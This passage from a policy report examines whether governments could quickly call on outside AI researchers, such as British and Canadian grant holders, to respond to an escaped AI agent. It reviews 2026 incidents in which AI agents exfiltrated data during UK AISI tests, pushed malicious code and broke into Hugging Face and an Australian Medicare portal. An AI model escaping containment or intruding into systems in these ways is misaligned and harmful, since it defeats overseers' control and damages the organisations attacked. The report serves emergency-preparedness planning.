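| Test | CIFAR grant holders | Advisory group | National Research Council staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Yes, with CVs | Yes, all ten | Yes, as employees |
| Skilled | Three current projects are close | Several strong candidates | Some work on agents and evaluation |
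| Reachable | By email; nights and weekends unclear | Through the department, which runs the meetings | Through managers; nights and weekends unclear |
| Eligible | Unclear | Some have ties to AI companies | Probably the best of the three |
| Released | Universities decide | Enough for a meeting, not for two weeks | The government is the employer |
| Willing | No sign that CIFAR asks | Yes, to give advice | More likely, as part of a job |

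CIFAR is unusually well placed to identify the researchers on the projects it funds. Applicants must supply CVs for themselves, their collaborators and any trainees they have already chosen, so CIFAR should know about many of the junior researchers whom a public announcement leaves out. The CVs also help CIFAR judge these researchers' skill. Winning an award is weaker evidence of skill, because the excellence of the applicants counted for only 15% of the score in the second Catalyst round, while potential impact on society counted for 35%.

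Grant holders would also need computing equipment. Nicolas Papernot, who co-directs the programme, said in early 2025 that the government's C$2 billion for computing was "really just keeping us afloat" (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). A second-round grant holder can spend at most C$14,000 a year of the grant on computing. Professors who passed all six tests could therefore arrive with the right knowledge but no machines to test the agent on, unless the government or a company provided them.

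Some Canadian academics are evidently happy to work with the institute on almost exactly the subject of the example call. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* reports that in late 2026 the institute published guidance on containing AI agents, which researchers at the university and the Vector Institute had developed. Those researchers should be among the first names on any list.

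## The UK AI Security Institute's grant schemes

UK AISI chooses its own grant holders, and its researchers speak to many of them every month, so it should know them better than the Canadian government knows the people it funds through CIFAR. But the published terms of its grants do not require grant holders to help in an emergency, and many of the grants have probably ended.

### The three schemes

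UK AISI announced its first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The scheme aimed to protect services that use AI, such as hospitals and financial markets, rather than to make the models themselves safer. UK AISI ran it with two public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that the scheme received more than 300 applications and awarded 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for a year's work.

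The UK government then launched the Challenge Fund in March 2025 with the notice *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The fund offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 to researchers and nonprofits worldwide, for work on problems such as AI misuse and human oversight of autonomous systems. Applications closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site. The Contracts Finder notice lists 1 April 2026 as both the start and the end of the contract, so it doesn't show when the projects run. The fund could support 25 projects at the maximum grant, but UK AISI doesn't seem to have published a list of winners.

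The Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems act as people intend, is much larger. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million, and in February 2026 announced 60 winning projects and a new total of £27 million. The money comes from governments, charities, investors and AI companies. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The winners come from eight countries, according to the trade news site GovConExec, which cites the British government.

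A second round was due in summer 2026, and in March UK AISI still expected to open it. By August, UK AISI had said on the scheme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. It expects to run other academic grant schemes, however.

| Scheme | Launched | Projects | Size of grant | Total | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | 2024 | 20 | Up to £200,000 | Up to £4 million | 12 months |
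| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | No public list | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5 million | Unclear |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | 60 | £50,000 to £1 million | £27 million | 4 to 24 months |

The Systemic Safety projects were under way by June 2025 and the terms ruled out extensions except in exceptional circumstances, so all 20 should have finished by the middle of 2026. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that projects funded directly by UK AISI should last four to six months, while those in the scheme as a whole could last up to two years. If teams kept to this, most of the projects funded by the British government had finished by autumn 2026. The grants still running would then be mainly those funded by a foreign government, a company or a charity.

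### What a grant holder owes the government

Grant holders must produce research and report regularly to the government on its progress. Alignment Project teams can deliver papers, code, experiments or prototypes, and they also write a final report. Each team typically has a monthly call with its research sponsor, a UK AISI expert assigned to the project. Systemic Safety teams had a named project officer, submitted progress figures every quarter and attended workshops.

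Whether a team could drop this work to help with the example call depends on who funds the work. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which has published an example of its funding agreement for alignment projects. Under clause 2.2, the university or nonprofit receiving the money can spend it only on the agreed activities and cannot change them. But clause 2.4 lets the department change the activities, including their scope, on "reasonable written notice". In principle, DSIT could switch a project on evaluating agents to two weeks of work on the escaped agent.

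This is the most useful power in any of the British terms, but it would be hard to use quickly. Under clause 29.2, an email that arrives after 5pm or at a weekend counts as received on the next working day. If the department sent its notice at 6pm on Friday, the university would formally receive it on Monday. By 9am that day, only nine of the 72 hours would be left. A team eager to help would not mind, but a cautious university lawyer might.

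If a university refuses, the department can also only suspend or end the grant or ask for money back, none of which would provide a specialist within days. Clause 16.2 describes the funded work as research, and tracing rented machines through a cloud provider's logs may not qualify.

The university would worry more about liability. Clause 25 requires the recipient to cover claims against the department that arise from the recipient's actions in the funded work. If the department added emergency work to the grant and the team's advice caused damage, the university might have to cover claims against the government as well as claims against itself.

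Giving advice is easier because clauses 5.2 and 5.3 let recipients charge the grant for expert advice to government, within certain limits. They don't require recipients to give advice. The wording is about policy, so the grant would probably cover an hour on the phone explaining how AI agents behave, but probably not a fortnight in an operations room.

The Systemic Safety terms were less flexible. A team that lost two weeks to an emergency would have had to make up the time, and it needed written consent to spend the money differently. The funders could request extra information outside the normal reporting cycle, which teams had to make "all reasonable endeavours" to supply promptly. This was the closest the terms came to allowing urgent requests, but it covered information about the grant, so it would not have obliged anyone to join an emergency response.

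The terms deal with ordinary confidentiality but not with secret material. Clause 12 of the DSIT agreement requires recipients to protect the department's confidential information, which might include an unpublished test result, and to share it only with people who need it for the funded work. The agreement has no clause on security clearance, secondment or emergencies, and the checks before an award cover fraud, legal registration and finances. The Systemic Safety terms favoured publication. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), teams had to release software as open source unless the funders agreed otherwise in writing. A team that wrote a program to recognise the escaped agent would have needed an exception, since publishing it could help the agent avoid detection.

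### Researchers abroad and company money

Funding people in eight countries brings in more talent than funding them in one, and in an emergency a team in California could take over when people in London went to bed. But researchers abroad would find it hard to get British security clearance in time, and their own governments might want them too. CIFAR funds four of the alignment projects (Amii, 2026), so the Canadian government would have at least as good a claim on those teams as the British government. Their agreements may also differ from the DSIT one, in which case clause 2.4 would not apply.

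Some people are on several countries' lists. Yoshua Bengio advises the Alignment Project and leads the Canadian minister's advisory group, and LawZero, which he founded, has an Alignment Project grant. Adding the British and Canadian lists together would count him more than once, though he could join only one response at a time.

The Alignment Project's funders include OpenAI, which contributes £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, as well as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. If the escaped agent ran on an OpenAI model, ministers might hesitate to accept a reassuring finding from a researcher whose project OpenAI had paid for. The news aggregator Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI says its money does not affect which projects win, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder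 to score applications by its own criteria.

This conflict is much milder than that of an engineer who works for the company, because a professor with a grant from OpenAI still has a university salary if the company takes offence. UK AISI could also avoid most of the problem by recording in advance who funds each project, so that a duty officer could exclude researchers funded by the company that built the agent.

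One clear benefit of company money for emergency work is computing power. The Alignment Project can give teams dedicated cloud computing, and separate hardware where security requires it. Unlike many of CIFAR's grant holders, a British-funded team might therefore have machines ready for testing a copy of the agent, if UK AISI and the provider agreed to that use.

### Who could help with the example call

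UK AISI has published the titles of all 20 Systemic Safety projects and the names of their 48 leads. The table groups the projects by subject, though a few could also fit in an adjacent row.

| Usefulness for the example call | Projects | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the jobs in the call | 5 | Agents that operate computers (Oxford); how agents cooperate and compete (Edinburgh, King's College London, Leeds); secure ways to run models (Imperial) |
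| Useful alongside the technical work | 4 | Disinformation in security incidents (Alan Turing Institute); investigating AI incidents (Nottingham); high-hazard industrial sites (Health and Safety Executive); agents that check information (Oxford, McGill, Mila) |
| More useful in a different emergency | 4 | Language models in clinics, investment advice, self-driving vehicles, skills for working with robots and ships |
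| Little connection | 7 | Wearable devices, judicial decisions, workplaces and other topics |

The five closest projects have 12 leads, seven of whom study how several agents interact. Specialists in this were the hardest to find among NIST's members, so Britain may have experts missing from an American list. Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi at Imperial could plausibly help protect a computing cluster. But none of the projects is about finding rented machines and shutting down copies, which is the job that has five places in the example call.

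The Alignment Project is harder to sort. One of its two main research questions is how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, which is very close to the example call. But the scheme also funds mathematics, economics and cognitive science. UK AISI's announcement describes three projects: LawZero is developing an AI system designed to be safe, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the economics of incentives to AI, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the results of training more predictable. Of the three, LawZero's staff look like the strongest candidates for a call on a Friday night. The announcement links to a full list of winners, which anyone drawing up a call list would need to check project by project.

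For the Alan Turing Institute's project, Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell won funding to study AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents and how to reduce the risk of public disorder. In the example call, somebody might circulate a fake video of a minister telling people to empty their bank accounts. Officials would want to know how to respond, and this team would be an obvious one to ask.

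But the grant paid the three to study such events, on the same terms as the team studying wearable devices. If the government had called them one weekend in 2025, they could have declined without breaking any promise. The grant should have ended by now, so a call today would depend on someone at UK AISI remembering them. Their written advice on false videos may be more dependable than they are, because a duty officer can keep it on file and use it at any hour.

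### The six tests

Grant holders do well on the first two tests. UK AISI has the names of the project leads and their main collaborators. It also has good evidence of their skill, since it judged each alignment team's ability to deliver and then kept talking to most of the teams. However, UK AISI might need permission to turn the names into a call list. The Systemic Safety scheme promised applicants that it would use their personal information only to process their applications unless they consented to another use.

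They are also fairly easy to reach, at least during the week. The DSIT agreement lists contact details for each side's research lead and a more senior contact for disputes, but it does not require a phone number that works at night.

Little is known about which grant recipients would be eligible. The DSIT agreement bans activities that conflict with the recipient's duties under the grant, but this ban would not reveal whether a researcher owns shares in the company that built the agent.

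Employers may find it easier to release junior staff than professors. A postdoctoral researcher whose whole salary comes from a DSIT grant has no teaching duties, and clause 2.4 might let the department redirect the work it funds. A professor who spends one day a week on the project would still need the university's permission for the other four. The grant agreement is with the employer, so it ends if the lead researcher moves to another university.

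The application form for the Alignment Project has questions about publications, collaborators and budgets but none about emergencies, so it doesn't show whether applicants would be willing to help in one. The applicants care enough about AI safety to research it, which is encouraging, but many might be reluctant to spend two weeks on work they have never practised.

### Closer ties than a grant

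UK AISI could also call on the Alignment Project's advisers, such as Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. They have agreed to guide the scheme's research, so a request for help from UK AISI would not surprise them. But there are only seven named advisers, and one of them, Sydney Levine, is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind and might have to stay out of an emergency involving a Google model.

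Research partnerships cover more people. When UK AISI had just over 30 technical staff, it already claimed more than 20 partnerships with research organisations, according to a description reproduced by GrantForward, a directory of research funding. It is unclear how many still exist or what they require. A partner that has tested models with UK AISI would have a great advantage over a typical grant holder, because it and the institute would already have shared methods and perhaps sensitive results.

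Contracts can go further, because the government is buying a service and can specify how quickly it must be delivered. The charity adviser Founders Pledge argues that UK AISI and its counterparts have to subcontract or rely on outside experts to carry out their basic duties. If so, some contractors probably already have the accounts, confidentiality agreements and payment arrangements that an emergency would require. For the example call, UK AISI should phone an evaluator who already tests models under contract before it phones an equally skilled grant holder.

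Employers lend secondees to UK AISI for a few months or years, and the secondees work under the institute's direction. They would pass nearly all six tests, but they already work there, so they add nothing to the capacity that the emergency has exhausted. Former secondees and staff would add capacity. They know the institute's tools and colleagues, and some may have held clearances, although their new employers would have to release them. UK AISI doesn't seem to publish numbers for any of these groups, and a planner should ask for those numbers before counting grant holders.

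### Knowing whom to telephone

Grants could also help in an emergency without obliging recipients to help. They bring more people into the field and introduce them to officials, who then know whom to call. UK AISI had something like this in mind from the start. One aim of its Systemic Safety Grants was to fund groups of which it had "little awareness".

The evidence that the schemes enlarge the field is fairly good. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The Alignment Project's first £15 million was worth about $20 million. UK AISI also invited researchers who had never considered the subject, and the winners include economists such as Bergemann and Morris. Some of the money probably went to people who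 would have done similar work anyway, and newcomers on a six-month grant may return to their old subjects when it ends, particularly as there is no second round in 2026.

There is also decent evidence that officials get to know the researchers. UK AISI shortlisted 101 alignment proposals, and each team spent several weeks improving its plan with the institute's staff, who have therefore worked with the 60 winning teams and about 41 others. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the winners also receive continuing mentorship from UK AISI's scientists. After half a year of monthly calls, a research sponsor should know much better than from a CV who on a team is quick, careful and easy to work with.

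There is no evidence that the grant schemes produce help at short notice. UK AISI judged the first phase of the Systemic Safety Grants mainly by whether it found promising research for larger grants and built a shared understanding of the subject, so its own evaluation may never address this question. The relationships with researchers also belong to individual staff members, so UK AISI may well lose those contacts when a research sponsor's posting ends.

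## Who was called in the AI incidents of 2026

Governments had several chances to call on outside AI experts in 2026, when incidents hit companies, public agencies and UK AISI. There seems to be no public evidence that any government made an emergency call to members of the NIST consortium or to holders of British or Canadian research grants. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits on NIST's list of founding consortium members, investigated the best-known incident, but at OpenAI's request.

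The table lists five incidents in which AI systems attacked outside organisations or probably helped people to do so.

| Incident | Who investigated | Speed | Known role of consortium members or grant holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's cyber tests, July | UK AISI; Anthropic separately | Contained in about an hour | METR was to review it later |
| Irregular's cyber tests, July | Irregular | Unclear | Irregular, a member, investigated its own tests |
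| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, then METR and Redwood researchers | Outside findings in late August | METR and Redwood, working with OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare portal, June | Services Australia, then a wider government review | AI Safety Institute told nine days after OpenAI's warning | None known |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions, disclosed in November | Not public | Unclear | None known |

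### UK AISI's testing incident

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's own staff handled most of the response. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The people running the test began checking the agents' activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

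No surge pool could have helped in that first hour. Outsiders could have been useful over the next few days, when staff used software to search the records of all 122 test runs and experts also read them by hand. Twenty extra people could have taken about six runs each. But the agents were no longer running, so the institute could review the records at its own pace.

Some outsiders took part because the incident affected them. GitHub, the software platform the agents used, helped remove what the agents left behind and warn the users they had contacted. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, belongs to the NIST consortium and helps fund the Alignment Project, but GitHub would presumably have helped without either tie, since the agents had broken its terms of service. A maintainer of one of the targeted software projects had already rejected the agents' malicious code without any government asking.

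The models' developers were also obvious people to contact. According to OpenAI (2026), UK AISI told the company about the incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it. That is twice the 72 hours in the example call, though the delay mattered less because the agents had been switched off. Anthropic, whose model took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, later made its own assessment, which UK AISI (2026) acknowledged in its October follow-up.

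The technical work behind that follow-up took much longer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation, ran experiments on several models, and published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* on 23 October, 87 days after the alert. UK AISI's page lists six authors and no outside affiliations. Some Alignment Project grant holders could probably have done this work and spared the institute's own staff, but by then it was ordinary research that nobody needed to start within hours.

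UK AISI also planned an independent review by METR and was still settling the scope when it disclosed the incident. It did not say whether METR would work under a contract or some other arrangement. The institute's summary mentions the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, only as a source of advice for other organisations, though the NCSC may well have helped in ways the summary does not mention.

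### The incidents at OpenAI and Irregular

The US government heard early about the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the intrusion only after somebody had alerted the FBI. Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026), written for Fox Business, reports that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July. A Senate inquiry followed in September, according to Solender and Curi's *Scoop* (2026). Nobody seems to have publicly reported that outside scientists advised any of these bodies.

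OpenAI did bring in outside scientists: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked on the company's premises for a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August, 44 days after the last events they examined.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that people in the latent surge pool would come if asked. They had the right skills and were willing, and their employers released them. But there is no sign that the consortium was involved. OpenAI may simply have asked people it thought were good at this work.

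The request was also much smaller than the example call. Ten hours a day from all three researchers for six days would have come to 180 hours, compared with 2,400 for 20 people over two weeks. It is unclear how soon they started after OpenAI asked, so we can learn little from their work about who would come within 72 hours.

METR had two requests that August, because UK AISI also wanted it to review the British incident. Both could wait, but in an emergency a company and a government might want the same two or three people on the same weekend. A planner should therefore ask METR how many people it could send if OpenAI or Anthropic had already called.

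The researchers also depended on OpenAI for what they could see. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, but the researchers' own page gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted.

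METR would want much more access for a full investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run every model involved, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data. Much of this access would also matter in the example call. A government could assemble 20 excellent specialists by Monday but have almost nothing for them to examine because the company's lawyers were still discussing access.

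Irregular, a security testing company, had a separate problem with OpenAI models and told OpenAI about it on 29 July, the day after UK AISI's alert. Irregular paused the tests, investigated, and began a wider audit. The company has since appeared on NIST's member list, and its engineers look like natural candidates for the example call, but in late July they would have been busy with their own incident, as would many people at UK AISI and OpenAI. Similar models were failing in similar tests at the same time, so a planner shouldn't assume that one organisation's experts will be free when another's are busy.

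### The Australian and British government systems

The Australian government's own AI specialists were late to hear that an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent entered the portal on 19 June. OpenAI found the intrusion in a later review and emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, at 2.42am on 10 September.

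The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed it at 2.12pm the next day, almost 36 hours later, a delay that would use up about half the time available in the example call. They began checking the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday with help from penetration testing specialists, who look for flaws by attacking a system with permission.

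The news took nine days to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute, the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber coordinators. An outside researcher with a signed standby agreement could have helped before then only if Services Australia had known to call. The government's side failed the "reachable" test.

The government then set up a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might also have been affected. The Australian Government says its institute has research partnerships with CSIRO, the national science agency, and has completed a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks of several AI agents interacting. These partners are the closest Australian equivalent to British or Canadian grant holders. Consulting them would have been sensible, but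 there is no public sign that anyone did.

It is hard to say that anyone needed to call in outside experts. The intrusion into the Australian government portal was 83 days old when OpenAI reported it, and the Prime Minister said there was no evidence that OpenAI's agent had reached personal information, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. The urgent jobs were to fix the portal and check other systems for the same weakness, and an ordinary security team can do both.

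Even less is public about the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham confirmed the attack, which is said to have probably involved AI tools, and proposed a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. It does not name the investigators. If people carried out the attack with AI tools, the department would mainly have needed specialists in tracing human attackers, with perhaps one or two AI experts to explain what the tools could do.

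### Why silence is weak evidence

Much of the help outside experts give would never become public. A research sponsor at UK AISI could call a grant holder on a Saturday, get a useful answer in 20 minutes and tell nobody outside the institute. Experts who saw sensitive material would probably have promised not to discuss it. Members of the NIST consortium also have limits on what they can say publicly about their work there.

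Companies control much of the remaining information. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that what policymakers and the public learn about the incident depends on voluntary disclosure. In August, IAPS was still asking Congress to find out when OpenAI had discovered the breach and whom it had told. If those basic facts were missing, the names of informal advisers could easily be missing too.

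The lack of public reports is weak evidence that outside experts did not help. By a rough calculation, if they quietly helped governments in half of all such incidents and their help became public one time in five, the chance of seeing no public sign of it in five incidents would still be about 59%.

A large emergency call would be harder to hide. If 20 researchers left their jobs for two weeks, their colleagues would notice, and somebody would have to arrange pay and access. The lack of any such report is fairly good evidence that no government assembled a team of that size in these five cases, though officials could have asked a few people for advice without it being reported.

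The 2026 incidents are even weaker evidence of how experts would respond, because experts who were not called had no chance to refuse. Some incidents also require experts from outside these networks. For example, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported cryptographic weaknesses to the US government, the obvious people to consult were cryptographers, few of whom would be on a list of people who test AI models.

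### What governments are planning now

The British government has started to plan for a more serious incident. On 12 October 2026 it announced that the NCSC and UK AISI were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed for, and that dealing with it "will require the development of new expertise and capabilities".

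In the announcement, the government acknowledges that it doesn't yet have all the expertise it would need, but it doesn't say whether ministers want to hire more staff, train existing staff or call on outsiders. The "technical experts" it mentions will help work out the details of new measures, such as near-miss reporting, which is a very different job from responding to an incident outside working hours.

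Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that the digital department is also involved and that the work covers containing AI agents as well as responding to them. The government promised a National Cyber Action Plan "soon". Burnham's review of departments' defences came later, but there still seems to be no public detail about who would be on a response team.

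Ministers also want to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents. Such reports could help an emergency response more than a longer list of experts would. If OpenAI had found and reported the Medicare intrusion in June, the Australian government could at least have decided whether it needed help while the evidence was fresh.

British experts may also need permission from Washington. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, and that UK AISI had resumed testing them by October. If the example call came during another block, a London team with the right people might still be unable to run the model they needed to understand.

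American planning seems less specific, with little sign that it has gone beyond the AI Action Plan's call for standards and response frameworks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) named incident response as one of three capacities the government should build. Mehta (2026) argued in *Out of Bounds* that the Hugging Face intrusion had exposed deep flaws in how the United States oversees AI. There is no public sign that NIST has since asked consortium members whether they would help in the next incident.

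Canada does not seem to have published an AI incident plan that mentions outside researchers. The new money for its institute should help officials understand an incident, but they would still have to decide whom to call.

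## How other expert networks answered emergency calls

Governments have rarely, if ever, called on outside AI experts in an emergency, so the best evidence of how these experts might respond comes from other fields, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. In spring 2020, thousands of scientists and clinicians who had no duty to help offered their time within weeks. But the fastest useful work came from people officials already knew, and governments struggled to find roles for many of the others.

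The table compares four groups. "Used" means something different in each row, so the figures only give an idea of scale.

| Group | Tie before the pandemic | From call to useful work | Came forward | Used | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium | Working relations, no contract | 9 days | 43 member organisations; number of reviewers unpublished | More than 115 research projects supported | Could take only open research |
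| UK pandemic modellers | Standing advisory group | Days | More than 2,000 offers from outside the group | About 50 modellers in the group; more than 100 outside reviewers | Too few experienced people, with no time to train others |
| Clinicians returning to the NHS | Former registration and employment | No average available | 15,245 had passed checks by July 2020 | 2,140 employed by July; more than 4,000 in the end | Checks, matching and employers' decisions |
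| CanCOVID | None | 8 days to launch | More than 2,300 in about a month | Unknown | Few defined jobs for members |

### The supercomputing consortium

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium gave researchers free time on some of the world's largest computers. Its members, much like those of the NIST AI Consortium, were technology companies, universities, national laboratories and federal agencies. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), who helped to run it, report in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* that members signed no contract and agreed only to a simple statement of intent. Each would provide computing and expertise free of charge, at its own risk and without liability to the others.

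Dario Gil, the director of IBM Research, proposed the consortium to the White House on 17 March 2020, and the President announced it on 22 March. The first proposal arrived on 24 March, and the first project started on 26 March, nine days after Gil's approach. The National Science Foundation reported that 50 projects were active by 15 May.

The computers already existed, so the consortium's main achievement was to organise the people who granted access to them. Expert reviewers met every day at 11 a.m., according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *PSC Systems Support Urgent COVID-19 Science*. A second committee assigned the recommended projects to machines by the afternoon, and researchers could start computing as early as the next morning.

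Technical staff at the computing centres then had to open accounts and get the researchers' software running. This was the only stage that required a signed agreement, and the organisers expected it to be slow. Staff put these requests ahead of other work, and the stage typically took a day or two. NERSC, one of the centres, also offered researchers personal help from its staff.

Jake Taylor, the White House official who set up the consortium, credits existing trust for its speed. In the Belfer Center's *Research Communities*, Taylor explains that the same officials had recently worked with the supercomputing companies and agencies on a national computing strategy. An earlier quantum technology consortium, which Taylor also helped to build, took three years. The organisers could also borrow a proposal review system that the National Science Foundation already funded and that handled nearly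 2,000 requests a year, so they did not have to find reviewers, write rules and build a website from scratch in the same week.

When first volunteering, Taylor also noticed that everyone wanted to help, but often nobody had a clear idea of what would be useful. Sometimes it was best to leave other people to do their assigned jobs.

Gil said that the consortium had worked without any exchange of money or contracts (Route Fifty, 2021). But the National Science and Technology Council's official review, *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), found that the improvised effort had put a heavy burden on the staff involved and delayed other research. Those delays were possible because the computing centres could pause ordinary projects and most people accepted that the pandemic should come first.

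The reviewers considered more than 200 proposals, and the consortium supported over half of them. Brase and colleagues acknowledge that the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic was mixed. The projects closest to patients did less well than the basic science. The groups running them had less experience with supercomputers, faced restrictions on patient data, and had weak links to front-line medical staff. A team working on the example call could have the same trouble if it arrived quickly but could not see the agent's records or talk to the people shutting the agent down.

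Without contracts, the consortium's members also had no agreed way to protect secrets, so it accepted only work that researchers could publish. The National Science and Technology Council considered this model inadequate for several other uses, including cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, both of which the example call involves.

### Britain's pandemic modellers

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government already had a group of academics it could call on to predict how the virus would spread. The Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling (SPI-M) switched to an operational form, SPI-M-O, in January 2020. SPI-M-O reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gives ministers scientific advice.

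SPI-M-O first met about COVID-19 on 27 January, five days after SAGE did and four days before Britain confirmed its first two cases. It then met at least weekly for the rest of the year and grew to about 50 modellers. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021) reports that the group's members set up models and started producing results in days. In normal times a complex model can take six months or several years. The members worked this quickly largely by adapting models they already had, including one built for influenza.

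Membership committed experts to more than a typical research grant does. One modeller told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that they joined SPI-M in 2018, moved automatically to SPI-M-O, and worked throughout the emergency with only occasional days of leave. This is one person's account, but it is better evidence than a promise because it records what someone did.

Many members had also worked together for years, so they could criticise each other's results without first explaining the basics. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues mapped who had published with whom and found dense links within and between universities. But 16 of the listed contributors had never published with the others, so people could join without having done so.

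The group also had a secretariat of government scientists, whose job was to turn ministers' questions into problems that a model could address and turn the results into advice. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues write that without this link SPI-M-O "would be an academic forum". A co-chair told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that they regularly had to steer colleagues away from details that fascinated them but were irrelevant to the policy question. UK AISI's research sponsors might do the secretariat's job for AI researchers, although the institute would need many of them for its own technical work.

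Far more people wanted to help than the group could absorb. Early in the pandemic, the Royal Society, Britain's national science academy, called for volunteers under the name Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP). More than 2,000 individuals and teams replied, about 500 of them from outside universities. In *Getting the most out of maths*, Dangerfield, Abrahams and colleagues describe leading modellers who were already short of time receiving a flood of messages from would-be collaborators, some of whom had no related expertise.

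RAMP's organisers used the volunteers in three ways. They placed some in existing research groups that lacked a particular skill, and formed others into new teams on longer-term questions such as how the virus spreads indoors. More than 100 people, mainly experienced modellers, signed up to review new studies for government, often in 24 to 48 hours. An online forum with more than 550 members helped choose which studies to review.

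Reviewing suited outsiders because it was a small job with a clear end, and nobody had to teach them the government's models first. In an AI emergency, a researcher in another city could similarly check an evaluator's reasoning overnight, if the government could share it.

The more ambitious collaborations took longer to form. JUNIPER, a consortium of university modelling groups, was set up in November 2020, about ten months after SPI-M-O first met. It brought together 16 senior researchers from seven institutions, and Freiberger and Thomas note that UKRI, the main public research funder, paid for it. Many of these experienced groups were already producing evidence for the government, so JUNIPER made an existing effort easier to sustain and coordinate rather than answering the first call for help.

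Preparing in advance worked better. Members of SPI-M expected a question about reopening universities, so a working group began work on it in autumn 2020, before the government asked. In January 2021 the group supplied one of the few pieces of modelling on the subject that reached SAGE.

Much of the work depended on people doing more than their jobs required. In March 2023, 27 people who had worked on the response, 25 of them research staff, met for a day to discuss their experience. *Improving modelling for epidemic responses* (Sherratt, Carnegie and colleagues, 2024) reports exhaustion, depression, short-term contracts and people feeling unable to refuse requests. Teams relied on one or two people for key tasks. Even where there was money for extra staff, the people who could have trained them were too busy.

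The 27 attendees were volunteers, mostly from London and the south-east, and few had left the field. Sherratt and colleagues think the meeting may therefore have understated the problems. The meeting provides no estimate of how common burnout was among modellers.

Emergency work did little for academics' careers. Some contributed to confidential reports that they could not cite. Ministers also needed several groups to check a finding, but universities tend to reward the first group to publish it. One modeller's main recommendation to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) was to resolve this conflict between academic rewards and policy work. An AI researcher who spent two weeks on a secret investigation would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

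The British government is considering how to find experts beyond those it already knows. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its second report, with 19 recommendations, in November 2025 (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) lists open recruitment of experts to SAGE among them. The government's March 2026 response also has sections on a register of experts and on support for people who serve on advisory groups. People planning for an AI emergency would need to find out whether that register will include AI specialists.

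### Clinicians who returned to the NHS

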